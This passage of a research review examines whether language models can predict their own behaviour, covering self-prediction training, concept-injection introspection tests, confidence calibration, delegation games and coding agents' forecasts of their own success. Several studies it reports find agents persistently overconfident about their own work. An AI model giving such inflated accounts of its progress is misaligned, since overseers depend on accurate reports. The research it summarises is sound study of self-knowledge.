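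Giving a model a record of its own behaviour in related situations raised the correlation from 0.04 to 0.19. But Claude Sonnet 4, given the same records as an outside analyst, reached 0.28. The models had no special ability to interpret their own histories.

The four models fine-tuned on their own measured rates improved at the kinds of prediction they had practised, but the improvement didn't transfer widely, and the training changed their behaviour. A model could therefore learn a description of itself that had been accurate before the training but no longer was. Engineers would have to measure the new rates and train again, hoping to eventually reach a fixed point, where the description still matched the behaviour after training. M had the same problem with its forecasts of fuel shortages.

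The two papers conflict less than they first appear to. *Strangers to Themselves* proposes that a model may need to work out only the beginning of an answer to predict its second character, which it can do in a single run, whereas a rate summarises what the model would do across many conversations, which no single run contains. The paper suggests that training can only teach a model to look up such a rate as a stored fact.

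### Behaviour or construction

None of the improvements came from telling a model how engineers had built it. The models in *Looking Inward* learned from examples of their own answers, and Plunkett and colleagues' models learned from choices and correct reports. In *Strangers to Themselves*, the information that helped was the test questions and the record of past behaviour, which helped an outsider at least as much.

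Llama's construction matters to its self-predictions because the same weights produce both the prediction and the answer. Llama can benefit from this without being told about it. A written fact would help if the question concealed whose behaviour it was about. Suppose researchers ask Llama to predict the answers of "System K", which is a copy of Llama. The sentence "System K has the same weights as you" could let Llama simulate itself instead of guessing.

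Binder and colleagues made one comparison that involves a construction fact. They gave GPT-4o the Predict Tokens task from the Situational Awareness Dataset, which closely resembles their own questions. The model scored 26%, or 27% with a prompt reminding it that it was a language model. After self-prediction training it scored 41%, or 42% with the reminder. Training on similar tasks without self-prediction left the score at 26%, so practice with the format wasn't responsible for the gain. The reminder contains very little information about the model's construction, and a detailed account of its tokenizer might have raised the score more.

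## Networks that model their own internal states

Telling a model that it is a language model gives it the same information for every question, as would a full account of its tokenizer or weights. The network's activations, the numbers it computes while processing an input, differ from one question to the next, and no document written beforehand can contain them. If M could tell from its activations that it was guessing at a spelling, it would have information that the paper on its architecture couldn't provide.

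Every layer of a network uses activations from earlier layers. It is less clear whether a network can also use those activations to predict or report something about itself, and whether doing so improves its other predictions.

### Training a network to predict its own activations

An ordinary network for recognising handwritten digits takes the pixels of an image, computes the activations of a hidden layer, and uses those to assign a probability to each digit. Premakumar, Vaiana and colleagues (2024), in *Unexpected Benefits of Self-Modeling in Neural Systems*, added outputs that had to predict the hidden layer's activations for the same image. They trained the network to minimise

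L = w_c L_c + (w_s / n) Σ (âᵢ − aᵢ)²

Here L_c is the loss on the digits, a₁ to aₙ are the activations, and â₁ to âₙ are the network's predictions of them. The researchers chose the weights w_c and w_s to set how much each task counted. They repeated the experiment with small colour photographs and film reviews, training each version of each network ten times.

| Main task | Network | Accuracy with self-modelling |
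|---|---|---|
| Recognising handwritten digits | One hidden layer of 64 to 512 units | Little change, but the smallest networks failed when the extra task counted too heavily |
| Sorting photographs into ten categories | ResNet18, a standard image network | No improvement |
| Judging whether film reviews are positive | One hidden layer of 128 units | Slightly better |

In Maxwell's masked-weights example, the network had to predict numbers it never received as inputs. But the digit network's extra outputs receive the activations they have to predict, so in principle they could just copy them.

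But training can also reduce the error by changing the activations. Suppose a hidden unit has an activation of 0 for half the images and 10 for the rest, and the output always predicts 5. The squared error is 25 every time. Gradient descent could change the output to match the unit's activation. It could also adjust the weights that feed the unit until its activation is close to 5 for every image, which would almost eliminate the error without changing the prediction. Similarly, M could reduce its squared error by announcing a 0% chance of a fuel shortage, because that announcement made the weekend more predictable.

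Premakumar and colleagues expected this pressure to make the networks simpler. They measured the spread of the weights in the final layer, because inputs with weights near zero have almost no effect. They also estimated the real log canonical threshold, λ, which they interpret as the number of dimensions a network effectively has. The volume of nearby weight settings whose loss is within ε of the minimum shrinks roughly in proportion to ε^λ, so halving ε divides that volume by about 2^λ. When λ is low, many settings work about equally well, so the weights don't need to be very precise.

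Premakumar and colleagues removed the extra outputs before taking either measurement, so that they compared networks of identical structure. Self-modelling reduced both measures on all three tasks, apart from some odd λ values in small networks that had failed to learn the digits. The estimates of λ are slightly uncertain because the researchers chose the settings for the estimation partly by looking at curves, but measuring the spread of the weights requires no such judgement.

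Simplifying a network can remove useful information. The unit that now stays at 5 carries no information about the image. Losing its earlier variation makes the network worse if that variation helped to distinguish a 4 from a 9, but may help with new images if it only reflected accidents of the training images. Premakumar and colleagues suggest that greater simplicity may partly explain the small gain on film reviews. The network also learns nothing new about the digit by predicting its activations, because it computed them from pixels it already had.

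The researchers reported accuracy but not log loss, so they could have missed an improvement in calibration. They also compared the self-modelling networks only with networks that had no extra task. Training the networks to predict another network's activations, or penalizing large weights, might have simplified them just as much.

Self-modelling may be more useful for predicting others. Premakumar and colleagues cite work by Liu and colleagues on agents with a model of their own attention, the mechanism that determines which inputs they use most. This model helped modestly when an agent worked alone and much more when several had to cooperate. *Testing Components of the Attention Schema Theory in Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) suggests this may be because an agent can use what it has learned about its own attention to predict other agents. It also discusses the possibility that the extra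 component helps only by making the network more complex.

### Planting a concept and asking about it

The networks in those experiments had outputs designed for reporting activations. A chatbot reports on itself in words, and even a true report may come from its training instead of its current activations. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Jack Lindsey of Anthropic tested whether a model's reports depend on its activations by changing them and asking the model whether it detected the change.

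To inject the concept of bread, for instance, he recorded the model's activations at the end of the prompt "Tell me about bread" and subtracted the average for the same prompt with other words in place of "bread". The difference is a vector that represents bread inside the model. He then told the model that researchers could inject thoughts into its network and asked whether it detected one. On all but the control trials, he added the vector to the activations at one layer while the model processed the question and wrote its answer.

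A reply counted as a success only if it was coherent, claimed to detect a thought, named the right concept, and made the claim before mentioning the concept. The last condition rules out cases where a model starts writing about bread because of the vector and then infers from its own words that something is wrong. In one such case, the model denied detecting anything, wrote "amphitheaters" in the middle of describing its normal state, and only then reported an injected thought about amphitheatres.

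Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded on about 20% of trials when Lindsey used the best injection strength and a layer about two-thirds of the way through the network. The publicly released Claude models gave no false alarms in 100 control trials. Many failures were simple denials. In one of the stranger failures, a model injected with "ocean" replied that it detected no injected thought and that the ocean remained calm.

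These answers are less informative than the absence of false alarms might suggest. Suppose half the trials have a planted concept, and an observer has to predict which ones from the model's answers. The observer can be certain after a yes, but the model answers no 90% of the time, and after a no there is still a 44% chance that Lindsey planted a concept. The observer's average log loss is 0.89 bits, compared with 1 bit without the answers. If the true false-alarm rate were 3%, about the highest rate consistent with 100 trials without a false alarm, the reduction would fall from 0.11 bits to 0.06.

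Another of Lindsey's experiments is closer to something that might help a model predict text. He asked the model to say what word came to mind when it read a sentence, but replaced its reply with an unrelated word such as "bread". When he asked whether it had meant to say that, the model usually said it was an accident. If he had added the concept of "bread" to its activations while it processed the sentence, the model was more likely to say it had meant the word. Adding the concept after the reply didn't have this effect. The model's answer therefore depended partly on its earlier activations, not just on rereading the text.

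Lindsey suggests that tracking how likely each earlier word was generally helps a model, because this shows how predictable the text is. A model could recalculate those likelihoods from the text or look up the predictions it had already made. Looking them up would be a modest use of access to internal states in ordinary prediction.

### A detector or a bias towards yes

A planted vector might make a model more likely to say yes to any question. Lindsey tested for this by planting the same vectors while asking unrelated questions that the model would normally answer with no, and Opus 4.1 didn't say yes more often. But Hahami, Sinha and colleagues did find this bias in a much smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B (*Detecting the Disturbance*, 2025).

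At one setting, Llama's apparent 97% accuracy in detecting planted concepts came entirely from a general shift towards answering yes. The vector used to plant a concept made YES about 24 times as likely relative to NO when the question was about a planted thought, and about 25 times as likely for questions such as whether humans can breathe underwater without equipment.

The same model did much better on a question that such a shift can't help it answer. Hahami and colleagues planted a vector in one of ten sentences and asked which sentence it was, and at the best setting the model was right 88% of the time. An observer guessing at random would lose 3.32 bits per question, while one who used the model's answers would lose about 0.91 bits if the errors were spread evenly over the other sentences. Much more information about the activations reached the output than the yes-or-no question had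 revealed. Still, Llama may have no concept of a planted thought. The altered sentence might merely attract its attention, and then it would also tend to name that sentence when asked which one was dullest.

Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald tested two far larger open models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B, with 821 concepts. In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, they report detection rates of up to 54% for Qwen and 32% for Llama, depending on the layer, with no false alarms in 30 control trials for Qwen and 50 for Llama. At many layers, though, injecting a concept made Qwen as likely to say that another model had an injected thought as to say that it had one itself, so they put less weight on those layers. Even at one of the better layers, with a strong injection, Qwen claimed on 29% of trials to feel as though it had hands. It said yes more often when asked whether it had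 an injected thought, which suggests some real detection on top of a bias toward saying yes.

The models were much worse at naming what had been planted, and neither got more than 14% right at any layer. Of Qwen's 4,733 wrong guesses, 75% were "apple", which is also the word Qwen gives with 97% probability when told to name a word. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models detect that something is unusual but can't tell what it is, so they fall back on a typical guess. *Latent Introspection* (2026) offers some evidence that models can detect the content too. Lederman and Mahowald object that a planted vector makes its own concept more likely to appear even without recognition, and that the experiment doesn't clearly separate the two.

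*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) traces how Gemma 3 27B, a Google model, detects planted vectors. Some components respond to the vectors and suppress later components that would otherwise push the answer towards no. Naming the planted concept depends largely on other components. The research also suggests that training a model to deny having thoughts makes it miss real cases. When the researchers removed an activation direction associated with refusing requests, detection rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, while false alarms rose from 0% to 7.3%. If concepts were planted on half the trials, this change would increase the information each answer gives an observer about whether a concept was planted from 0.06 to 0.28 bits.

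Pre-training alone didn't produce the ability. The pre-trained version of Gemma answered yes about as often with a planted concept (roughly 40% of the time) as without one (42%). The researchers also tested OLMo, an open model with published versions from each stage of training. Training OLMo to imitate good replies wasn't enough for it to distinguish the two cases. It first did so after preference training, which raises the probability of a better reply relative to a worse one.

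This fits Maxwell's doubt that a pure predictor would identify itself in its data, but it isn't decisive. A pre-trained model asked about its thoughts is predicting what the assistant in a transcript would say, and may have no reason to consult its own activations. However, *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* also found that the detection circuit itself was absent before this later training.

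### Explaining a computation from inside and outside

Li, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, applied the comparison between self-prediction and cross-prediction to what happens inside a model. They fine-tuned models to answer questions about a target model, training them on answers obtained by examining or altering the target. The target stayed fixed, so a model "explaining itself" was a fine-tuned copy explaining the original.

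In one task, the explainer predicts the effect of replacing some of the target's activations. For example, the target processes "Paris is the capital of" with some activations taken from "Rome is the capital of", and the explainer predicts whether the answer changes and to what. In another task, the target answers a multiple-choice question that comes with a hint, and the explainer predicts the answer it would give without the hint. The table gives the percentage of predictions that were exactly right.

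| Change | Target | Explained by itself | Explained by the other model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replacing activations | Qwen3 8B | 64% | 54% |
| Replacing activations | Llama 3.1 8B | 49% | 42% |
| Removing a hint | Qwen3 8B | 83% | 58% |
| Removing a hint | Llama 3.1 8B | 64% | 57% |

As in *Looking Inward*, each model answered questions about itself more accurately than the other model answered them. Without fine-tuning, Qwen answered only 9% of the hint questions about itself correctly.

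The advantage in the activation task doesn't come mainly from reading the activations. Li and colleagues also trained Qwen without giving it the replacement activations, and it still predicted its own answers with 60% accuracy, more than Llama achieved with them. Qwen may instead benefit from processing the same text in much the same way as the target, as in the self-simulation that Binder and colleagues proposed. The hint questions contain no activations, and an outsider could do even better on them by deleting the hint and running the target again.

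In a third task, the explainer received a direction in the target's activations and had to describe the text that activates it, such as the names of cities. The scores below, out of 100, are for descriptions of directions in Llama 3.1 8B.

| Explainer | Score |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B itself | 76 |
| Its predecessor, Llama 3 8B | 77 |
| Its chat version | 77 |
| Qwen3 8B | 70 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, learning to translate the activations from scratch | 64 |
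| Llama 3.1 70B, with a translation trained beforehand | 74 |

Llama 3.1 8B did better than Qwen, but no better than the models most closely related to it. Scores generally rose with the similarity between the explainer's activations and the target's. With Gemma 2 9B as the target, the chat version beat the target itself by 57 to 43. Every explainer received the same direction, so none had private information about it. A similar model had an advantage because it already used nearly the same numbers to represent the same things, while a different model had to learn how the target's numbers corresponded to its own. This makes it easy to train a model to explain itself, but doesn't give the model privileged access.

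### What access could be worth

Li and colleagues measured how accurately models predicted their own answers after a change, and the planted-concept experiments measured how well models detected a change. Neither tested whether access to internal states improved a model's predictions about anything else.

The gain could be small even where access is real. Suppose a planted vector disrupts M's letter counting, cutting its success rate from 40% to 10%, and researchers plant one for half the words. If M always gives a confidence of 25%, its average success rate, its log loss is 0.81 bits per word. If M detected every planted vector and gave 10% or 40% to match, its loss would be 0.72 bits. If it detected them at Opus 4.1's rate, with no false alarms, its loss would be 0.80 bits. Researchers could test this by asking for M's confidence in its count, without mentioning planted thoughts, and checking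 whether the confidence fell on the disrupted trials.

A drop would still not show what happens when nobody interferes. Lindsey points out that models never encounter planted concepts in training, so the mechanism that detects them must have developed for some other purpose. He doesn't know what that purpose is. The mechanism would help M with ordinary letter counts only if it also responded to something that happens when M is guessing.

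## Predicting one's own success

Even if M can't detect when it is guessing at a spelling, it can use a count of its past mistakes. Suppose a system claims 90% confidence in every answer and gets 70% right. By the formula used for the petrol station, its expected squared error is

0.7 × 0.3 + (0.7 − 0.9)² = 0.21 + 0.04 = 0.25

If a system gives itself a 90% chance of success on every task but succeeds on 70% of them, its mean squared error is 0.25, the same as if it had said 50% every time. Saying 70% every time would lower the error to 0.21, because it removes the 0.04 that comes from the gap between the predicted and actual success rates.

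The correction requires only a track record. With just 20 marked answers, the system could estimate its success rate well enough to reduce the expected error to about 0.22. It wouldn't need to read its own code, and anyone else with the same 20 marks could make the same correction. However, *Position* (2026) points out that a model can't compute its own success rate without an outside source of correct answers.

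To get an error below 0.21, the system has to give different forecasts for different questions. If it is right 95% of the time on half the questions and 45% on the other half, and forecasts those rates for each half, the error drops to about 0.15. Researchers usually measure the ability to separate successes from failures by AUROC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen success had a higher forecast than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5, a perfect ranking gives 1, and this system would get 0.80. AUROC ignores calibration, so a system could divide all its forecasts by ten and keep the same score.

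### Asking a model whether it knows

Much of the later work builds on *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022), which tested Anthropic models with up to 52 billion weights. The largest models' probabilities were well calibrated on multiple-choice questions with lettered options. The researchers then tried two kinds of self-assessment.

In one experiment, the model wrote an answer, read it back, and gave a probability that it was true. These forecasts were poorly calibrated and mostly close to 50% until the prompt included worked examples. For short answers, they also improved when the model could read several other answers it had given to the same question. Anyone who read those answers, not just the model, could treat disagreement among them as a reason for doubt. The task also doesn't require self-location, since the models couldn't distinguish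 their own text from text someone else had supplied, as Kadavath and colleagues note.

In the other kind of self-assessment, the network predicted whether it would succeed before it answered. The researchers added an output for the probability that it would answer correctly, and trained it on trivia questions. They sampled 30 answers to each question, so if 20 were right, the network learned to predict two-thirds. These results were again a track record, but the network could generalise from them. On new trivia questions, its predictions were well calibrated and had an AUROC of 0.86. When asked which state's rodeo hall of fame dates from 2013, the largest model predicted an 18% chance that it would answer correctly. The prediction rose to 78% when the prompt included a Wikipedia article about the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame, although the training had included no such articles.

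Forecasts on new kinds of task were much less reliable. After training on trivia alone, the largest model's forecasts separated the arithmetic problems it would get right from those it would get wrong with an AUROC of 0.93, but their squared error was 0.19. Training on several kinds of task, including arithmetic, cut that error to 0.04. When the trivia-trained model forecast whether it could supply the last word of a passage, its squared error was 0.43, far worse than forecasting 50% every time. It gave low forecasts for nearly all the passages. Broader training reduced this error to 0.11.

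### Another model with the same record

A model that forecasts its success well may only have learned which questions are hard for everyone. Kadavath and colleagues examined this with two models, A and B, which had the same architecture but different pre-training text. They compared the models' forecasts on questions that only one of them got right. A's average forecast of its own success was 46% on the questions only A got right and 41% on those only B got right. B's average was 48% on the questions only B got right and 41% on those only A got right. The forecasts therefore contained a little information specific to each model.

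Each model was also trained on the other's record. B learned to predict A's successes as well as A did, with an AUROC of 0.863 for both. A predicted B's successes slightly less well than B did, with 0.846 against 0.872. Since the two architectures were identical, B's small advantage in predicting its own successes can't have come from anything in a description of its architecture.

*Generalized Correctness Models* (2025) extended the outsider's side of this comparison by training one model on the results of many. That model predicted other models' successes as well as its own. It outperformed both models trained only on their own results and the confidence that much larger models stated for themselves.

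Results like these could still hide some privileged access, because two models that fail the same questions can each predict the other's failures from its own. *Masked by Consensus* (2026) therefore uses questions where the models' results differ to compare predictors that read a model's own activations with predictors that read another model's. It also warns that a model may have an advantage only because its activations are more informative in general, in which case it will be good at predicting other models too.

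### Answering or handing over

The forecasts so far were numbers that a model stated or that researchers trained it to produce. Ackerman (2025), in *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs*, used games instead of asking for forecasts. Models are trained on many people's descriptions of doubt, so they can write a convincing one whether or not anything inside them corresponds to it. Psychologists who study animals can't ask for a description, so they let the animal skip trials and observe whether it skips the ones it would have failed. Ackerman adapted this idea into two games and tested 17 models from six companies on science questions and obscure facts.

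In the Delegate Game, a model sees each question and either answers it or passes it to a teammate, trying to maximise the team's score. Suppose M's teammate gets 40% of letter counts right, whatever the word. M also gets 40% right overall, but it scores 75% on the half of the words whose spellings it has stored and 5% on the half where it guesses. If M answers for the words it has stored and passes the rest to its teammate, the team gets (75 + 40) / 2, or 57.5%.

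Before playing, the model read 50 earlier questions with marks for the teammate's answers. In the standard version, it saw its own answers but no marks for them, so it had no track record of its own. Claude Opus 4.1 sometimes invented one, giving its score as 22%, 64% and 36% in explanations of different decisions.

Ackerman measured each model's actual ability in a separate test and checked whether it chose to pass on the questions it had got wrong in that test. A model might do this just because those questions look hard to anybody, so he statistically controlled for subject, type of answer, human difficulty ratings, length and the share of characters that weren't letters. For models whose probabilities were available, he also controlled for the model's estimate of how many college-educated people would know the answer.

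The remaining correlation between past success and the decision to answer was never above 0.3, so success accounts for at most 9% of the remaining variation in the decisions. The correlation between the decision and the model's uncertainty in the earlier test, measured by how evenly it had spread its probability over the options, reached nearly 0.5. This second correlation is a fairer measure of whether a model uses its uncertainty, because a model can be confident and wrong. Newer models generally did better on both measures.

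Most of the models made poor use of the information they had when deciding which questions to delegate. Nearly 30% of the surface features that significantly predicted delegation were associated with questions the models were better at. For instance, some models delegated questions with numerical answers, although they did better than average on them. Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet raised a team's score above that of the team's better member, by 5.4 points on multiple-choice science questions and 8.6 points on short factual questions.

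Avoiding self-reports made a difference. When Ackerman asked models how confident they were, their answers followed surface difficulty more closely than their delegation decisions did, and usually followed their measured uncertainty less closely. But his statistical controls represent an outsider who sees only the question. An outsider who also had the model's results on hundreds of similar questions would know much more, and Ackerman didn't include one.

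*Search2Skill* (2026) found a similar pattern when models could search for missing information before answering. Four Qwen3 models chose to search 27 to 36 percentage points more often on questions they went on to get wrong. Questions that look hard to everyone could produce much of this gap.

### A second chance at the same question

Ackerman's other game tests whether a model can predict its own answers. The model sees a question from the earlier test and is told, truthfully or not, that its answer was wrong. It must then choose a different answer without seeing the old one. This feedback is useful only if the model can work out what it answered before.

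A model that could always anticipate its original answer would change it every time it was told the answer was wrong. But with four options, a model with no idea what it had said could pick at random and change its answer 75% of the time, so a high rate alone is weak evidence that a model can anticipate its answer. All the models stayed well below 75%. Ackerman compared each model's rate with its rate after a neutral message saying that its answer had been lost, and divided the increase by the largest increase possible. For example, a model that changed 20% of its answers after the neutral message and 50% after being told it was wrong would score 0.375, because its rate rose by 30 of a possible 80 percentage points. The best models scored about 0.5.

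He then looked for signs of other strategies. A model that picked at random should do no better than chance on questions it had originally got wrong. One that deliberately chose implausible answers wouldn't favour its original second choice, and one that made its choices noisier would spread its probability more evenly. On both sets of multiple-choice questions, only GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini changed their answers more than usual and showed none of these signs. Models that succeeded in one game didn't reliably succeed in the other, so judging whether one knows an answer seems to be a different skill from anticipating what the answer will be.

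### Learning from failure

A model that is wrong in the Delegate Game loses only a point. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) made failure cost models hypothetical money. They first asked models to predict their success on 1,140 short programming tasks without attempting them. Every model was overconfident, though most ranked the tasks by likelihood of success better than chance. Larger and newer models weren't generally better, except among the Claude models.

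*The Self-Execution Benchmark* asked models to write a multiple-choice question that they would probably get wrong. It reports that nearly all of them wrote factual questions whose answers they clearly knew.

Next, Barkan and colleagues offered each model nine contracts in a row. The model earned a dollar for a correct program and lost a dollar for a faulty one. Before accepting or declining each contract, it estimated its chance of success. It could see all its earlier contracts and their results. Exactly half the contracts across the experiment were within its ability, so a model that accepted everything would break even on average, while one with perfect foresight would make 50 cents per contract offered. The researchers explained in the prompt that a failed contract was a sign of overconfidence.

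All the models stayed overconfident. GPT-4.1 barely changed its forecasts or its decisions, and its profit stayed near zero. Claude 3.5 Sonnet lowered its forecasts only somewhat, but by the fifth contract it was accepting only about half the offers, and its profits rose. Its AUROC didn't improve, but the record made it more cautious, which let it profit from its existing ability to rank the contracts. In general, the models' decisions were close to rational given the probabilities they stated, so it was their inaccurate forecasts that cost them money.

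Barkan and colleagues drew the contracts from 271 tasks that all the original models had solved and 193 that all of them had failed. Anyone with one model's results could therefore have predicted whether each of the other models would succeed on every contract, although the study didn't test an outside predictor. The game required a sense of which programming tasks are hard for language models, but no knowledge specific to the player.

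### Agents in the middle of a task

In the last experiment, ten models worked on 499 real software problems and after every action gave a new forecast of whether they would succeed. Only four of the ten ranked the tasks significantly better at the end than at the start, even though a model learns more about a problem as it works. The Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked. Their confidence rose quickly on tasks they went on to complete, but it also rose, more slowly, on tasks they failed.

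Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, found the same overconfidence in newer models on 100 harder software tasks. One instance of a model did the work, and other instances forecast its success from the task description, the unfinished work or the finished program. None had a record of past results. The table gives the squared error of their forecasts and, for comparison, the error from always forecasting the model's overall success rate.

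| | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual success rate | 35% | 22% | 27% |
| Average forecast after reading the program | 73% | 77% | 61% |
| Squared error before the work | 0.33 | 0.77 | 0.34 |
| Squared error after reading the program | 0.40 | 0.65 | 0.36 |
| Squared error after looking for bugs | 0.31 | 0.51 | 0.26 |
| Squared error of always stating the success rate | 0.23 | 0.17 | 0.20 |

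A single number from a track record beats every forecast in the table. For GPT-5.2-Codex, Kaddour and colleagues also tried a standard statistical correction that replaces the model's stated probabilities with the success rates observed at those probabilities. It reduced the average gap between forecast and actual success rate from 42 points to 1, while asking the model to look for bugs reduced it only to 30. The correction was fitted to 100 tasks and may do less well on new ones. It also can't improve how well the model ranks tasks by likelihood of success, which was poor, with an AUROC of 0.58 after reading the program.

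All three models ranked the tasks by their chance of success slightly better before the work than afterward, when they could read the finished program, though the differences were within the noise. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible program distracts a model from how hard the task was. In one case, a forecaster gave a 45% chance of success beforehand because the solution depended on an exact name that it couldn't look up. Another instance gave 82% after seeing a tidy program, but the program failed.

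GPT and Gemini also judged each other's programs, but on only 25 tasks. On GPT's programs, both models had an AUROC of 0.55. On Gemini's programs, Gemini scored 0.57 and GPT scored 0.39. Twenty-five tasks are too few to establish whether a model judges its own work better than another model does.

Models are also overconfident on other long tasks. In *Last Step Matters* (2026), models halfway through a task gave an average confidence of 77%, but only 31% of the attempts succeeded.

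### Training on outcomes

If a model doesn't learn the right lesson from a few failures in a prompt, engineers can train it on many more. In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, Hathidara (2026) did this with a small Qwen model that stated a confidence at every step of a task. The training rewarded forecasts with a low squared error against the final result. Hathidara also built a much simpler predictor that used only the step number and the length of the model's output. The table gives the AUROC of both predictors.

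| Task | Model before training | Model after training | Step number and length only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Household chores in a text simulation | 0.52 | 0.68 | 0.79 |
| Text adventure games | 0.58 | 0.72 | 0.86 |
| Online shopping | 0.46 | 0.85 | 0.80 |

Training improved the model's predictions on all three tasks, but on two of them an outsider who couldn't read any of its work would have predicted better, presumably because an attempt still going after many steps has usually gone wrong. The model also learned something beyond this pattern, since its AUROC was still between 0.63 and 0.81 when Hathidara removed the effects of step number and length, while the untrained model's was close to chance.

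When the model trained on the chores while doing them, the average gap between its confidence and its success rate fell from 42 points to under 12. From the first step, it could recognise which chores it was likely to fail. It had more trouble telling a good attempt from a bad one at the same chore. A model's view of its own progress ought to help most with distinguishing such attempts, because an outsider could learn the difficulty of each chore from the same results.

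Training a model to judge its own ability may also change that ability. In *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models*, Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues (2026) therefore compared each trained model's forecasts with what it could do after training. Reinforcement learning gave the best balance between judging well and still being able to solve the problems.

Other researchers put a record of the model's past performance in the prompt without changing its weights. *REHEARSE* (2025) shows a model how its earlier statements of confidence scored. *Confidence Comes from Experience* (2026) retrieves similar past tasks, each with the model's stated confidence, the outcome and a lesson. It then averages a statistical estimate from those tasks with the model's own estimate based on them. An outsider with the same records could compute the statistical estimate without consulting the model.

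### How long a task will take

Models also misjudge how long their work takes, and knowing what they are could plausibly help. In *Can LLMs Perceive Time?*, Garikaparthi (2026) asked four families of models to estimate how long they would take on 68 tasks. Their estimates were four to seven times too long. They predicted minutes, as a person might need, for work that took them seconds. On pairs of tasks chosen so that the harder-looking one was quicker, GPT-5 correctly identified the slower task only 18% of the time.

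In *AgentTime* (2026), two coding agents, Claude Code and Codex, estimated how long tasks would take them, "a frontier AI agent" and "a skilled human". They expected to be slightly faster than other frontier agents. But when they explained the estimates for their own runs, they listed the technical steps and never mentioned being AI agents.

Suppose M predicts that a 600-token reply will take 30 seconds. If the prompt states that M produces 100 tokens a second, M can divide 600 by 100 to get 6 seconds. M would have to apply the figure to itself and estimate the length of its reply, which models do badly. The figure depends on the computers that run M as much as on M's design, and a user could measure it with a stopwatch.
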